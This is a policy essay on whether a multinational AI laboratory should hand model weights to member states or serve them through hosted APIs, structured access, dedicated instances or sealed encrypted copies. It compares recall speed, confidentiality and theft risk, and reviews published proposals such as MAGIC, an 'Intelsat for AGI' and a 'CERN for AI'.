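# Serving a joint AI laboratory's models to member states instead of handing over the weights

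## Model weights, hosted models and why a copy cannot be recalled

A joint AI laboratory is an organisation that several states fund and govern in order to develop advanced AI models together. Any proposal for one has to settle what members receive in return for their contributions. The laboratory can give each member a copy of the finished model to run on its own machines, or it can give members access to a hosted model, which stays on computers controlled by the laboratory or by a custodian, a body that holds the model for all the members. An official who types in questions and reads the answers would notice little difference in daily work. But a state that leaves the laboratory still has any copy it was given, whereas it can lose access to a hosted model within minutes.

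If a state can join the laboratory, take a copy of the model and withdraw, the laboratory's rules on safety and misuse bind that state only for as long as it likes. A state that would lose its benefits by leaving has a reason to stay and follow the rules.

### What weights are and what it takes to run them

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, describes a model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, in which each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so whatever the model learns is stored in them.

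Running the finished model, called inference, means turning a request into numbers, passing them through the model's layers and producing the answer one word fragment at a time. Inference does not change the weights, so a model file that a ministry has run for five years works as well as it did on the day it arrived, though some of what it learned is out of date.

Producing a model's weights is far more expensive than running a copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* puts pre-training, the first stage of training, at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, the French company Mistral trained Mistral Large 4, a model with about one trillion weights,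 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. Mistral released the weights for anyone to download on 29 October 2026, and according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, every example in the model's documentation runs on eight processors, one five-hundredth of the number used for training. This is partly because the model divides its weights among 128 specialised sub-networks and uses only four of them, plus a shared one, at each step. Eight processors run one copy, so a state that wanted to serve its whole administration would need many such machines, but it could buy them as demand grew.

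According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, a thief who has obtained a model's weights also needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture to use it without restriction. The structure of the weights might itself reveal the architecture. A member state that receives the weights lawfully would presumably get the architecture with them, and would then need only the computing power. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives hardware costs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights from the American company Meta. Stored at one byte per weight, the model needs 405 gigabytes of memory and at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $200,000. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, it needs twice the memory and at least 11 processors, which cost about $300,000.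 Servers, electricity and skilled staff cost extra, and hardware prices fluctuate, but these are still small sums for most governments.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, falls between training and running a model in the hardware it needs. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fine-tune all of Llama's weights at 3.25 terabytes, which is roughly the memory of forty H100s. Methods that need less memory train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Either way, a state that holds the weights can adapt the model to its own law or language without anyone's permission, and it can also remove the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that protective techniques can at best make the work onerous.

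Having a model's weights lets the holder use the model at once, but does not give it the ability to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights from the techniques behind them, which can serve for several later generations of models if the holder also has the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Such know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The weights reveal some of it, as the paper notes, but nobody can read a full training recipe from them. A joint laboratory therefore has to guard its techniques as well as its weights, and scientists seconded by member states will go home knowing a good deal about those techniques, however the laboratory serves its models.

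### Why a copy is easy to keep and hard to find

Take a model with one trillion weights and store each weight in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary pocket-sized portable drive. At two bytes per weight, it takes up two terabytes, which still fits on a single drive. Copying one terabyte over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

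According to RAND, the size of model weights helps the defender, because a company can more easily notice or block someone copying terabytes out of its systems. This applies when the defender runs the network. Once a member state has its own copy, the weights are on that state's network, and the laboratory cannot see the traffic there.

A treaty could require a state that leaves the laboratory to delete its copies of the weights. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe the drives that the state presents, but they would have no good way to establish that there is no other drive. Running the model is easier to detect than storing it, because it takes servers and power, but a server with eight processors looks much the same from outside whether it runs the laboratory's model or one that anybody may download. Developers can put a unique pattern into a model's weights to make it recognisable,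 and a laboratory could presumably give each member's copy its own pattern. But the *International AI Safety Report* lists the resistance of such marks to later changes in the model as an open problem, and a mark only identifies a copy that somebody has already found.

Most research on irreversibility concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models come with "no undo button". A hosting website can take the file down, but people who stored it locally still have it and can pass it on. Giving a copy to one government is more limited than publishing it, because there are fewer holders and a government has treaty partners to answer to. Some states would probably delete their copy, but it still "cannot be recalled" in the sense that the laboratory cannot make a state delete it or check that it has.

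### One state under each arrangement

Imagine a state that joins a joint laboratory in 2028 and withdraws in 2031.

Under weight transfer, the laboratory gives the state a copy of the weights that it can run without further consent. The state's engineers load the file in a national data centre, and the ministries' requests stay on the state's own machines, where the laboratory cannot see them. The state fine-tunes the model for its health service. In 2030 the laboratory finishes a better model and sends a second file. When the state withdraws a year later, its licence lapses and the deliveries stop, but the 2030 model and the version adapted for the health service still work as before.

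The laboratory has to do its safety work before it delivers the weights, because it can do little of it afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that, in public releases, the safeguards a developer applies while a model is in use are largely unavailable once the weights are out, so the developer has to set its margin of safety differently. Each member's copy is also one more place from which somebody could steal or leak the weights, so if twenty members hold copies, the weights are about as safe as they are with the least careful member. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, though it reports no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft as of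 December 2025.

Under hosted access, the same state receives credentials in 2028 instead of the weights. A ministry's software sends each request through an API, an interface between a user's programs and a hosted model, to a data centre the laboratory controls. The servers there check the credentials, run the model and return the answer. The laboratory can log requests, limit their number or refuse some, and if it finds a flaw it can repair the model for every member at once. In 2031 it cancels the credentials, and the ministry's next request returns an error message. The state keeps the answers it has already received and the staff who learned to work with the model, but it has no copy of the model to run.

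Companies have long served their best models in this way, and for a related reason. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it gave third parties access through an API so that weights and source code would "remain controlled". Outside the company, OpenAI distributed the weights only to Microsoft, its technology partner.

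The *International AI Safety Report* sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with their training data and code. When a member state leaves, the boundary that matters is between fine-tuning a model through an API and downloading it, because the provider can withdraw any form of access short of a download.

### What an exit clause can end

An exit clause can end a state's legal right to use a model, its practical ability to use it, and its supply of newer models. But a state that has its own copy of the weights can still run the model after losing the other two, a distinction that lawyers drafting a treaty might miss.

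| At exit | After weight transfer | Under hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to use the model | Ends | Ends |
| Ability to use the model | Continues | Ends when the laboratory cancels the credentials |
| Supply of newer models | Ends | Ends |

Open-weight models can already be used in ways their licences forbid. The licence of Mistral Large 4 lets a user train the model further and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer the model as a service to others needs a separate licence, according to news.at. Nothing in the file stops a company that has not bought one. Özcan and colleagues point to a more serious case, the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade. They conclude that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governance than the legal restrictions on them. A treaty between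 governments is a stronger instrument than a private licence, but it would not make unlawful use technically impossible either. It can attach diplomatic consequences to such use, and it may well deter a hospital or a bank that does business in other member states. It will be least effective against use by a military or intelligence service, which outsiders are least likely to notice and which the laboratory probably has the most reason to fear.

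Cutting off new models works against any state that withdraws, because it does not require that state's cooperation, but it works slowly. A state that leaves with the laboratory's current model is fully up to date at first and falls further behind with each new release, at a rate that depends on how fast the models improve. The state also stops receiving repairs, so if the laboratory discovers a dangerous flaw in the model a year later, the state will still be running the flawed version after the members get the fix.

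Once a member state has the weights, an exit clause ends its right to use the model and its supply of updates, but the state can still run its copy. Only hosted access lets the provider withdraw the model itself, by ending that access.

### The same switch, used on a member that stays

Hosted access can be recalled because someone can stop the service, even for a state that is still a member. The servers check whether a set of credentials is valid. Anyone with authority over the list of valid credentials, or just technical access to it, can remove a member during a dispute over trade or an unpaid bill, or because the government of the country where the servers are located has ordered it.

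Solaiman and colleagues list the provider's ability to block users at any time as one benefit of an API, and stable access to the same version "with no external dependencies" as one benefit of running a model locally. They do not connect the two points, but the power that gives the provider a safeguard also exposes users to losing access. Short of blocking a user, the provider can limit how many requests the user sends or change the model behind the API without notice. A member might get a weaker model than its neighbours for some time before it could prove anything.

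Transferring the weights removes the fear of a cutoff for every model already delivered, because a state with the file can run it through any dispute as long as it has chips and electricity. With hosted access, the more a state would lose by leaving, the stronger its reason to stay, but also the more it has to fear from a cutoff while it is still a member in good standing. The laboratory cannot keep the power to cut off states that leave without also creating this risk for members. It can decide who holds that power and how many of them must agree before anyone uses it. A government weighing membership will want to know both before it lets its hospitals or its tax office depend on the service.

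## Ways to give a state the use of a model without its weights

Hosted access comes in several forms. A member can share one interface with all the others, have its own servers in the laboratory's data centre, or have an encrypted copy of the model in a building on its own soil. None of these forms gives the member weights that it can read or alter. But they differ considerably in who can read the member's requests, who can change the model, and what somebody has to do to cut off the member's access, so a government that worries about a cutoff has good reason to care which form it gets.

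### A shared API

With a shared API, all members send their requests to the same pool of servers, so one country's tax office and another's health ministry may be using the same processors at the same time. This is cheap because members can use capacity that others leave idle, and they can pay for the text they process instead of renting whole machines by the hour. But members also compete for the servers, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that high demand can slow an API's responses.

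The laboratory can read whatever the members send. Encryption protects a request on its way to the data centre, but the model needs the readable text. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that an ordinary server holds the request, the answer and the weights unencrypted in its memory while it runs a model. The machine's administrators can read all of it. If the laboratory promises not to look, the members have no way to check. Only the laboratory can change the model, and a change reaches every member at once.

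The laboratory cuts off a member state by cancelling its credentials, and it can restore access just as quickly. It can also cancel one ministry's credentials and leave the rest of the government connected.

People who evaluate AI models call plain API access "black-box access" because the user sees only the model's inputs and outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators currently get no more than this. A member state with a plain API therefore knows about as much about the model's inner workings as most outside evaluators, which may not satisfy a state that has paid for part of the training.

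### Structured access and the right to inspect

A laboratory can keep the weights and still offer much more than a question-and-answer service. Shevlane (2022) made the original case for this in *Structured access*, arguing that developers could let others benefit from their models without disseminating them openly. People would use a model at arm's length, so that dangerous capabilities stayed out of general circulation and safe ones remained available.

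Giving a state the use of a model without its weights takes two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model, for what and how much. Modification controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering the model or reverse-engineering it. Use controls do little without modification controls, because a user who can retrain the model to answer questions about weapons can get round a rule against asking them. Shevlane preferred hosting to local copies for this reason. A developer that hosts its model can even let a user fine-tune it without handing over the weights, by running the training on the developer's own machines. Shevlane accepted that a developer could protect a local copy with encrypted weights and a licence key that expires, but he thought this less secure, and the developer would no longer see what the user was doing.

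Later work has mostly concerned how deep the access should go. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. White-box access also includes fine-tuning, the full set of activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result).

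Much of this does not require the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box tools without direct access to the model's weights. The inspector sends an experiment to the laboratory, whose servers run it and return the measurements. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) states that researchers can study a base model through an API without its weights. A base model is the version that exists before a developer trains it to behave as an assistant.

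*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access as a combination of a group of users, a part of the model and a style of use, such as sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. This is a useful way to write down members' rights. A joint laboratory could let a member's tax office sample answers, its AI safety institute inspect activations, and its universities fine-tune through an API. Because each permission is separate, the laboratory could suspend the universities' fine-tuning after an incident without interrupting the tax office's access.

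Inspectors are limited by time as well as by depth of access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with the American company Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the longest assessments of models take more than 20 working days. Members of a joint laboratory could secure much more time by writing a standing right of inspection into the treaty. They would also want the laboratory to keep old versions running, so that inspectors can still check claims about them. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* observes that older models often become unavailable.

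Deeper inspection carries some risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used the probabilities a model returned to work out its size and details of its architecture. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how the degree of access affects the risk that someone steals or duplicates a model as an unanswered research question. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards can probably contain the danger, and that seems right for a moderate number of known inspectors working under legal obligations. For the most sensitive material, a laboratory could use a clean room, an isolated physical or digital environment where inspectors can examine the material but not take it away.

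The laboratory can still read everything an inspector sends. An institute that suspects a hidden flaw in the model would have to run its tests on the laboratory's own machines, where the laboratory can see what it is looking for. The laboratory is also still the only party that can change the main model. Cancelling credentials cuts off access, as with a plain API. Access can also end by default, since the controls that Charnock and colleagues borrow from other industries include temporary accounts that disable themselves. After a cutoff, the inspector keeps its notes and results.

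### A dedicated instance in the laboratory's data centre

A dedicated instance is a set of servers that runs the model for one member only. The laboratory keeps the servers in its own data centre and maintains them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish this from hosting on shared infrastructure, but say little about the consequences of the difference. For a state, the main benefit is probably reserved capacity. If another member's exam season or natural disaster overloads the shared service, the dedicated servers still respond at their usual speed. However, the member has to pay rent on the machines even when it uses them less, such as at night and on holidays.

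The member can also run more of the surrounding system itself. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI failures, lists what an organisation typically has when it deploys another company's model: the logs, the standing instructions given to the model, the document stores it consults and the records of actions that AI agents took, but not the weights or the training data. (The paper calls this grey-box access, using the term more loosely than Charnock and colleagues do, since it involves no view inside the model.) A member with a dedicated instance could have the same material and so could investigate a wrong tax assessment itself, which it could do only in part through a plain API.

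The laboratory can still change the model on a dedicated instance, but it no longer has to update every member's model at the same time. It could agree to leave a member's version unchanged for a year, or to announce each update in advance so that the member can test it. On ordinary servers, the member has only the contract to rely on, because the laboratory's administrators can still load a different version.

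The same administrators can read the member's requests unless the instance uses confidential computing, which prevents a machine's operator from seeing into a running program or tampering with it. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the operator cannot access. If the laboratory ran a dedicated instance this way, its staff could maintain the servers without being able to read what the member's ministries asked.

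A laboratory that cannot read requests also cannot notice misuse, such as a member's intelligence service using the model to break into another member's networks. The laboratory could put an automatic filter inside the protected memory to refuse some requests without showing them to anyone, but the filter would miss things that a human reviewer with a month of logs would catch. I do not think any technical arrangement removes this conflict between keeping requests private and detecting misuse.

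To cut off a dedicated instance, the laboratory blocks the member's connection, stops the servers and erases the weights from them. This takes minutes and happens inside the laboratory's building. It could disrupt the member more than losing a shared API, because the member also loses access to whatever it has stored next to the model, such as its logs and document collections. A careful member would keep copies of these at home.

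### A sealed copy on the member's soil

A sealed copy is the reverse arrangement, in which the member owns the building and the servers, and confidential computing protects the laboratory's weights from the member. The requests never have to leave the country.

A simple licence check would not stop a member from running a readable model without permission, because its engineers could bypass the program that checks for the licence. Cheng (2025) rejects this arrangement in *OML*, a talk about models that run on the user's machine but only with the owner's permission. In the hardware-based design he describes, the owner encrypts every weight, and the key becomes available only inside a protected area of the processor. On the Intel and Nvidia hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, a sealed copy would work roughly as follows.

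1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and delivers the file. Without the key, the file is useless.

2. The member's server starts a protected area, called a trusted execution environment. The main processor encrypts the memory in this area with keys that the server's own operating system never has. The protection extends over the connections to the AI processors and between them.

3. The hardware measures the software that has started in the protected area and signs the result. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This is remote attestation, and it gives the laboratory evidence, from hundreds of kilometres away, that the server is a genuine protected machine running approved code.

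4. The laboratory's key server compares the measurement with its list of approved versions. If they match, it sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The laboratory could also require several key holders to agree before this happens.

5. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and begins to answer requests.

6. The key comes with a licence that expires on a fixed date. Before that date the server repeats the attestation and receives a new licence. If it gets none, the software erases the key and stops.

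Neither side can change the model alone. The member cannot alter the weights, and if it alters the approved software, the measurement no longer matches and the key server does not release the key. The laboratory can prepare a new version but needs the member to install it. The laboratory therefore cannot swap in a weaker model without the member's consent, but it also cannot fix a flaw everywhere within the hour. It could refuse to renew licences for the flawed version, which would force members to update by their next renewal date.

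The laboratory has no access to the machine, but it wrote the software that handles the member's requests. To keep the laboratory from reading them, the member would want to examine that software before trusting it and block all outgoing traffic except the renewal messages. Both sides also have to trust the manufacturers, because the whole procedure depends on their signatures. Cheng lists this dependence as a weakness of the approach. It will bother governments more than companies, because Intel and Nvidia are both American.

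Physical possession of the machines weakens all these protections, so a laboratory should not regard a sealed copy as being as safe as weights that have never left its own building. Cheng adds a theoretical limit that applies even if the hardware holds. A user with an unlimited number of authorised answers can in principle reconstruct what the model does from the answers alone, so the owner has to cap their number. (Distillation through an ordinary API raises the same problem.)

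### What happens when nobody renews the licence

The laboratory stops a sealed copy by declining to renew its licence. The copy keeps running until its current licence expires, so the delay depends on the licence terms the parties set.

Suppose each licence lasts L days and the server renews it every R days, well before it runs out. After the laboratory stops renewing, the copy keeps working for

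at least L − R days and at most L days.

The member's copy also keeps working through any interruption shorter than L − R days, such as a storm taking down the connection or a failure of the key server. With a 30-day licence renewed daily, the member can go 29 days without contact, and a state that has left the laboratory can use the model for another 29 or 30 days. With a one-day licence renewed hourly, both periods drop to about 23 hours. No setting lets the laboratory cut off a departed state quickly and also lets members withstand long interruptions, because both periods depend on L − R.

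Letting the copy run when it loses contact, and stop only when it receives a signed order, does not solve this, because the member controls the cable. A state that expects such an order can disconnect the server, and from inside the protected area this looks the same as an outage caused by a storm. A copy that can run indefinitely without contact will therefore also keep running through a cutoff, at least if the member wants it to.

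The parties have to choose whether the member's copy of the model keeps running when renewal fails. If it stops, the laboratory can cut the member off, though more slowly than it could through an API, and the member runs the risk that someone will do so. If it keeps running, the member has a secure supply of that version of the model, but the laboratory can no longer take it back.

A copy that continues still differs from a transfer of the weights. The weights remain encrypted, so the member cannot freely fine-tune them, remove the safeguards or move the model to unapproved machines. Any replacement server must also go through attestation and obtain the key like any other. If the laboratory refused keys for new servers, the copy would disappear over some years as the old ones wore out. Power cuts are another problem, because the key sits in protected memory, which empties when the power fails.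 If the server must then get the key from the laboratory again, the member has little security of supply. A copy meant to continue therefore needs a protected store for the key on the member's own soil.

A laboratory could combine the two. For instance, it could let members keep an older, less capable sealed model that never expires, as a reserve for hospitals and emergency services, while its newest model stops working unless renewed. This is easier to justify the less dangerous the reserve model is.

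### What confidential computing costs in 2026

Sealed copies would be of little practical use if the protection made the model too slow, as fully homomorphic encryption does. This method lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them and would need no trust in a chip manufacturer, but Cheng puts its overhead at around 1,000 times. At that rate, work that now takes eight processors would take about 8,000.

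Protected areas in the hardware add far less overhead, and customers can now rent them. In slides from 2025, Cheng still described AI processors with this feature as commercially unavailable, but Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran the tests in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* on one in Google's cloud.

The measured overheads vary a lot:

| Benchmark | Hardware | Cost of protection |
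|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% of throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | 15–17% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | One to eight Nvidia B200s | Under 1% to about 3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One Nvidia B200 | 35–39% |

Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in software and workload. Calculations inside the processor run at almost full speed in protected mode. The slowdown occurs when data moves into or out of a processor, or between processors, because the system has to encrypt it. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the slowdown shrank as requests grew longer and the server handled more of them together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same bottleneck on the H200, the H100's successor, and finds that its own attestation layer adds no further overhead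 to answering requests.

Asad and Grunseid show that the speed lost in protected mode depends heavily on how the software is tuned. On a single processor, standard software lost more than a third of its speed, while their modified version lost less than 1%. With a model of 229 billion weights, the loss was about 1.5% on four processors and about 3% on eight, where more data has to travel between processors. For short answers of 256 word fragments, the loss on eight processors rose to 14%, so a ministry that uses the model to sort forms would lose more speed than one that uses it to draft reports. Training lost 10–13% of its speed in the better configurations.

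Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that benefits from low figures, and they measured one machine that they had tuned themselves. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested two smaller models on a rented machine, and their results are probably closer to what a government would get in its first year. Serving the same load in protected mode would have required 18–21% more processors, and users waited 22–28% longer for an answer to begin. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point. The added hardware and delay are tolerable for a state that wants to keep its tax records hidden from the laboratory.

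These tests measured speed, not whether the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid assume the security guarantee holds and did not time the attestation. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off. Eight B200 processors have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory between them, enough for a one-terabyte model. A model that has to be spread over several servers is harder to protect efficiently, because confidential mode currently blocks the fastest way of moving data between servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown.

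Licensing built into the hardware is much less mature. The processors in these benchmarks encrypt, isolate and attest, but they do not enforce an expiry date, so in a sealed copy the approved software has to do that. A chip could in principle hold the licence and stop working once a signed permission ran out, but for AI processors this still appears to be a proposal rather than something a joint laboratory could order. A licence in the software stops only one model, whereas a licence in the chip could stop everything the member runs on it, including models unrelated to the laboratory. Members would have reason to resist that, and it seems unnecessary for recalling a single model.

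The table compares the forms on the assumption that confidential computing works as intended.

| Form | Speed of recall | Confidentiality of the member's requests | Risk of theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API | Seconds to minutes | Low: the laboratory can read them | Lowest |
| Structured access with inspection | Seconds to minutes | Low: the laboratory also sees the inspector's tests | Somewhat higher, depending on depth |
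| Dedicated instance | Minutes | Low on ordinary servers, high with confidential computing | Low: the weights stay in the laboratory's building |
| Sealed copy that stops without renewal | Hours to weeks, depending on the licence | High, if the member can check the software | Higher: the member possesses the machines |
| Sealed copy that continues | Years, as the hardware wears out | High, if the member can check the software | Higher, and for as long as the copy exists |

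## What proposals for joint laboratories say about who holds the weights

Researchers and think tanks have published several plans for joint AI laboratories, most of which give more detail on funding, membership and voting than on what happens to the finished model. A government considering one of these plans would want to know who holds the weights, who may use the model and on what terms, and what a member loses if it leaves, but some of this information is in endnotes and some is missing.

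In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people can. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its signatories would enforce a ban on everyone else and share the benefits equitably. Whether members receive the weights or only access to the model would matter more under this monopoly than in an open market, because a state that lost access could not buy anything comparable elsewhere. More recent plans rely less on a worldwide ban and more on incentives, including use of the model.

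### Intelsat and its shared technology

One of the most detailed plans borrows from the satellite organisation Intelsat. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recounts the organisation's history. In 1962 the US Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite communications system with other countries. The United States had the technology to build one alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and thought a shared system would be a better victory. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat launched its first satellite the next year and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. COMSAT managed the system for its first 15 years, and other companies competed to develop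 the satellites.

Members put up capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their capital, and free access to all inventions, technical data and information. They could also own and operate earth stations.

Intelsat's satellite service was a kind of hosted access. A member country sent its calls from an earth station to satellites that Intelsat owned, and Intelsat could in principle have stopped carrying those calls. It could not have withdrawn the technical data in the same way, because engineers who had studied it would still know it after their country left Intelsat.

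According to Forethought, European members of Intelsat mainly gained access to the technology and a say in running the system. Before joining, they had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough. Eutelsat, a European organisation, became the first regional satellite system in operation in 1982. Intelsat's data is unlikely to have hurt, but the dates alone do not show how much it helped.

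Even then, Intelsat's openness was limited. Armed forces ran their own classified satellites, and US arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about them.

### Encrypted weights, and access for countries in good standing

In January 2026, Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill builds on this precedent to propose an "Intelsat for AGI" and drafts a treaty in plain English. He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop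 the models, which it would own.

The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, if this proves technically feasible. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, or six if there are nine founders. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

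These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The same encryption would also help with the separate problem of a founding state leaving, because that state would take home only a fragment it could not use. The draft has no rule on returning that fragment.

Non-member countries "in good standing" can buy API access to the models the project makes available. To qualify, a country must verifiably not have trained a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's permission, and must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It also receives a small share of the profits and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that are not in good standing get none of this, and members exclude them from all trade related to AI.

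Members receive everything that non-members in good standing receive, plus profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips.

Under the draft, a member that withdrew after three years and trained nothing above the limit would presumably become a non-member in good standing and keep buying API access. It would lose its votes and its right to buy frontier chips. The draft does not settle what would happen to its investment. The state would lose access to the model only if it started a forbidden training run or attacked a member, so access in Forethought's plan is a reward for compliance that is open to members and non-members alike.

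Continuing to serve a state that has left peacefully makes sense if the main danger is a rival project that cuts corners on safety. Cutting that state off might drive it to build its own model, which the joint project exists to prevent. However, the rule does little to keep the paying members together, because a state could leave, let the others finance the training runs, and then buy access as a customer.

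A non-member customer also has no say in whether it stays a customer. The members decide whether a non-member is in good standing, and this is a "major decision" that requires a two-thirds majority of their votes. A state that left would lose its vote on these decisions and become subject to them.

Releasing a model's weights is a major decision as well. The preamble to the draft treaty makes release hard to justify, because it defines a secure model partly as one that nobody can realistically alter to make it unsafe. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, so a capable model would probably fail this test as soon as its weights left the project. Taken literally, the definition rules out giving copies to member governments as well as publishing them.

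Members of the "Intelsat for AGI" would not get the weights, although Intelsat's members got the technical data. Neither Forethought's history nor the later 2026 plan explains this change outright, but both contain probable reasons. The history argues that the United States may be less willing to share AGI than communications satellites because AGI's military uses will matter more, and that sharing it could run into legal obstacles even if governments agreed. It suggests giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and a wider group less. The 2026 plan is stricter and gives no founder a readable copy of the weights, to guard against a takeover by the United States and theft by outsiders who might build more advanced systems unsafely.

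Weights are also useful much sooner than satellite designs, since a state only needs servers to run them. A country with complete satellite designs still needed a factory and a rocket. France and Germany launched a communications satellite in 1974, but on an American launcher, and Europe did not have its own until 1979.

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, possibly because it is meant as an interim arrangement with final terms to follow, as Intelsat's first agreements were. Intelsat's interim period lasted less than nine years. Forethought's draft sets the deadline for final terms at five years after AGI is developed or 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI proves difficult to develop, members could go almost two decades without any agreed rules on leaving.

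### Licences and what they leave open

The United States would lead the "Intelsat for AGI". Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, instead propose a laboratory for "bridge powers", countries that have considerable AI talent and computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone, and that want to depend less on American and Chinese models. They project that by 2028 a single leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and its computer cluster more than $20 billion, and they argue that these countries could afford this together.

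Under the memo's proposal, members would get "guaranteed, cheap access" to the models. It addresses who would hold the weights only in endnote 30. According to the note, the founders would decide whether to license the models, deploy them through a central body that gives members access, release them openly, do something else or combine these options. The memo assumes licensing for illustration. Another endnote leaves deployment to the members, who would weigh their uses, their sovereignty and the cost.

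That is understandable in a memo meant to get governments to negotiate without making their choices for them, but it leaves the guarantee with almost no content. If the laboratory hands over copies, no one can take away a member's access to the models it has already received. If a central body runs the models, members' access depends on that body keeping its promise. And if the laboratory releases the models openly, members have no more access than anyone else.

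Abecassis and colleagues do not say whether a licensee would run the model itself. They probably mean that it would, because they list licensing separately from central deployment. The licensee would then need a copy of the weights, perhaps a sealed one. Elsewhere they expect companies in member countries to concentrate on applications and on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. For post-training, these companies would need either the weights or a service that runs the training on the laboratory's machines, so a plain API would not be enough.

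Members could contribute money, computing power, data or skilled people, and their licensing rights and access could grow with their contributions. A member that stopped contributing would presumably lose access in the same proportion. If the laboratory had already given that member weights, the member would lose access only to future models. The memo has no provisions for members that leave.

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a laboratory with many members would find it harder than a single country to withhold its technology, because its members have different strategic interests. They count this as an advantage, but the same differences could make it hard to cut off a state that has left. Some remaining members will trade with that state or depend on it for defence, and will want an exception.

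Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, take a more definite position. They write for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and propose a laboratory for the states of the European Economic Area together with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. In their plan, who holds the weights of a model depends on how dangerous it is:

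1. The laboratory publishes its models at first, so that anyone can build on them.
2. When a model would pose too grave a risk if published, the laboratory licenses its weights to qualified firms, which help to fund its programmes in exchange.
3. When a model raises extreme security concerns, the laboratory keeps the weights and serves the model itself through a new product team.

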